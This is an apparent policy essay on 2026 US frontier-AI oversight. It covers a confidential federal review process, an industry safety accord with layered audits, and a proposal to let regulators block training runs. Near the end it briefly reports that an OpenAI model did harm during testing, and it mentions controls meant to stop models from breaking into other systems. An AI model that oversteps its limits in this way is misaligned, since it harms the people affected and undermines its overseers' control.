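By 2026 the federal government had a process for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. The process was voluntary, and its terms were confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish them. While the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers consider a model's ability to find and repair flaws or only what attackers could do with it. Government directives had already led Anthropic to pull some of its models, so the question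 has practical consequences.

The accord of 29 September deals with who checks a company's controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: the controls themselves, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive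 order and industry accord*.

An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works without knowing how the company weighs a delayed patch against a prevented attack. The accord therefore leaves that choice to the developer, as the state laws do, but without their penalties. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards include a level of risk at which a company must stop, the accord would start to resemble the EU code.

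Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have much more authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

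If regulators could block training, they would have to weigh a model's harms and benefits before it exists. Evaluators can test how well a finished model attacks and repairs software before its release, but before training they can only extrapolate from earlier models. That can be unreliable, as shown by the sudden jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in exploiting known Firefox flaws. Officials would probably give the benefits little credit, because they might find it easier to imagine a disaster than to forecast thousands of patches by a future model.

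Models can do harm before release, as an OpenAI model did during testing, which is a good reason to intervene that early. But blocking a training run also prevents developers from giving the model to defenders first. Officials would need to decide whether to count that loss, and how to treat the possibility that a company in another country trains a similar model anyway.
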